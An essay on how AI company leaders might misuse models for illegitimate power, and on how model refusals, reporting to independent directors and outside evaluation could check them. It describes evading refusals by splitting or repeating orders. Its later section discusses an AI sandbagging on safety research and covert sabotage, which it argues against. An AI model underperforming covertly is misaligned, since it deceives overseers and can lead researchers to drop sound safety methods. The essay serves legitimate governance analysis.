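In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to help anyone gain or keep power illegitimately. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. This reasoning resembles Forethought's warning about leaders who no longer need human cooperation. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gain it by a fair process, can be held to account, and act openly.

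The chief executive who wants to slant the advice given to government customers would do badly on these tests, because the plan depends on secrecy and would help the company escape accountability to its regulators. But the order might not look like an attempt to gain power, because the chief executive could split it into harmless-looking requests to separate AI agents, much as a need-to-know rule splits work among employees.

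OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, deals with power more generally. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it would not let people use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. When it reorganised the document in October 2026, it made faithfulness to human intent the foundation and listed human agency as another of its five values. Under this version, models should serve what people value within firm boundaries set by OpenAI.

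Both documents are open to the objection that a company's leaders write its rules and can change them. They can also leave a public rule unchanged and train a private model differently. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says it has specialised models that don't fully fit it. Retraining one model might pass for ordinary maintenance, so it could avoid the scandal that would follow if leaders dismissed twenty employees for refusing an order.

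A leader who wants a more obedient model may need help to build it. If AI does most of the training work, the existing model would have to help train its successor, and it might refuse. The leader could instead use an older model or a few loyal engineers, but the engineers might reveal the plan. A company could make such a change harder by requiring several people to approve any new rule about refusals, and by letting outside evaluators test whether its internal models still refuse improper orders from the chief executive.

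A leader can also repeat an order that an AI has refused. If a model refuses an improper order 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in a hundred attempts is 63%. A leader who gave the same order to a hundred employees would create a hundred witnesses. The AI's refusals would restrain the leader much better if the company automatically reported each one to a director who doesn't answer to the chief executive. The first attempt would then have a 99% chance of alerting the director.

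Without a system like that, AI can do only part of what human staff can. It can refuse and object, but it has no career to give up in protest. It is also not supposed to go to the authorities on its own. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is meant to more or less rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission, at least for now, because its judgement isn't yet good enough and mistakes could do a lot of harm. This is sensible, since a company may run thousands of copies of a model, and one misunderstanding could produce thousands of false accusations. But it means that if Claude replaces the log reader, who could have gone to a regulator, concerns about what is in the logs would normally be raised only inside the company.

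### Refusing openly and failing quietly

A model might also resist by doing bad work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse on some safety research without saying so, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

Hidden underperformance can obstruct a bad leader. If attempts to build a model that slants its advice keep failing, the chief executive may give up without ever learning why. Hidden underperformance also has an advantage over open refusal, which shows the leader what behaviour to train away. Some Google DeepMind staff considered secret research strikes for similar reasons.

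Secret sabotage by an AI is a poor check because nobody else learns that anything is wrong. A director who reads an AI's open refusal to slant advice finds out about the plan, but if the AI agrees and then deliberately does the job badly, the director sees only a failed training run. Deliberate failure can also be hard to distinguish from bad luck. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of ordinary tasks and deliberately lowers its success rate to 50% on tasks it dislikes. In a comparison of a hundred tasks of each kind, the expected gap would be ten percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

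The AI may also mistake a legitimate safety test for an attempt to do harm, as a new employee might. If it refuses openly, a researcher can explain the purpose of the test, or accept that the AI has a point. If it quietly does bad work, the researcher may drop a good safety method because it seemed to fail. Staff would also have to doubt everything else the AI told them, including its reports on what the leadership had asked other agents to do.

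An AI that refuses openly still can't stop the company's leaders from retraining it. Its refusal is useful mainly because someone else might read about it before the retraining is finished. In the company with twenty staff, reading about it would be the log reader's job.
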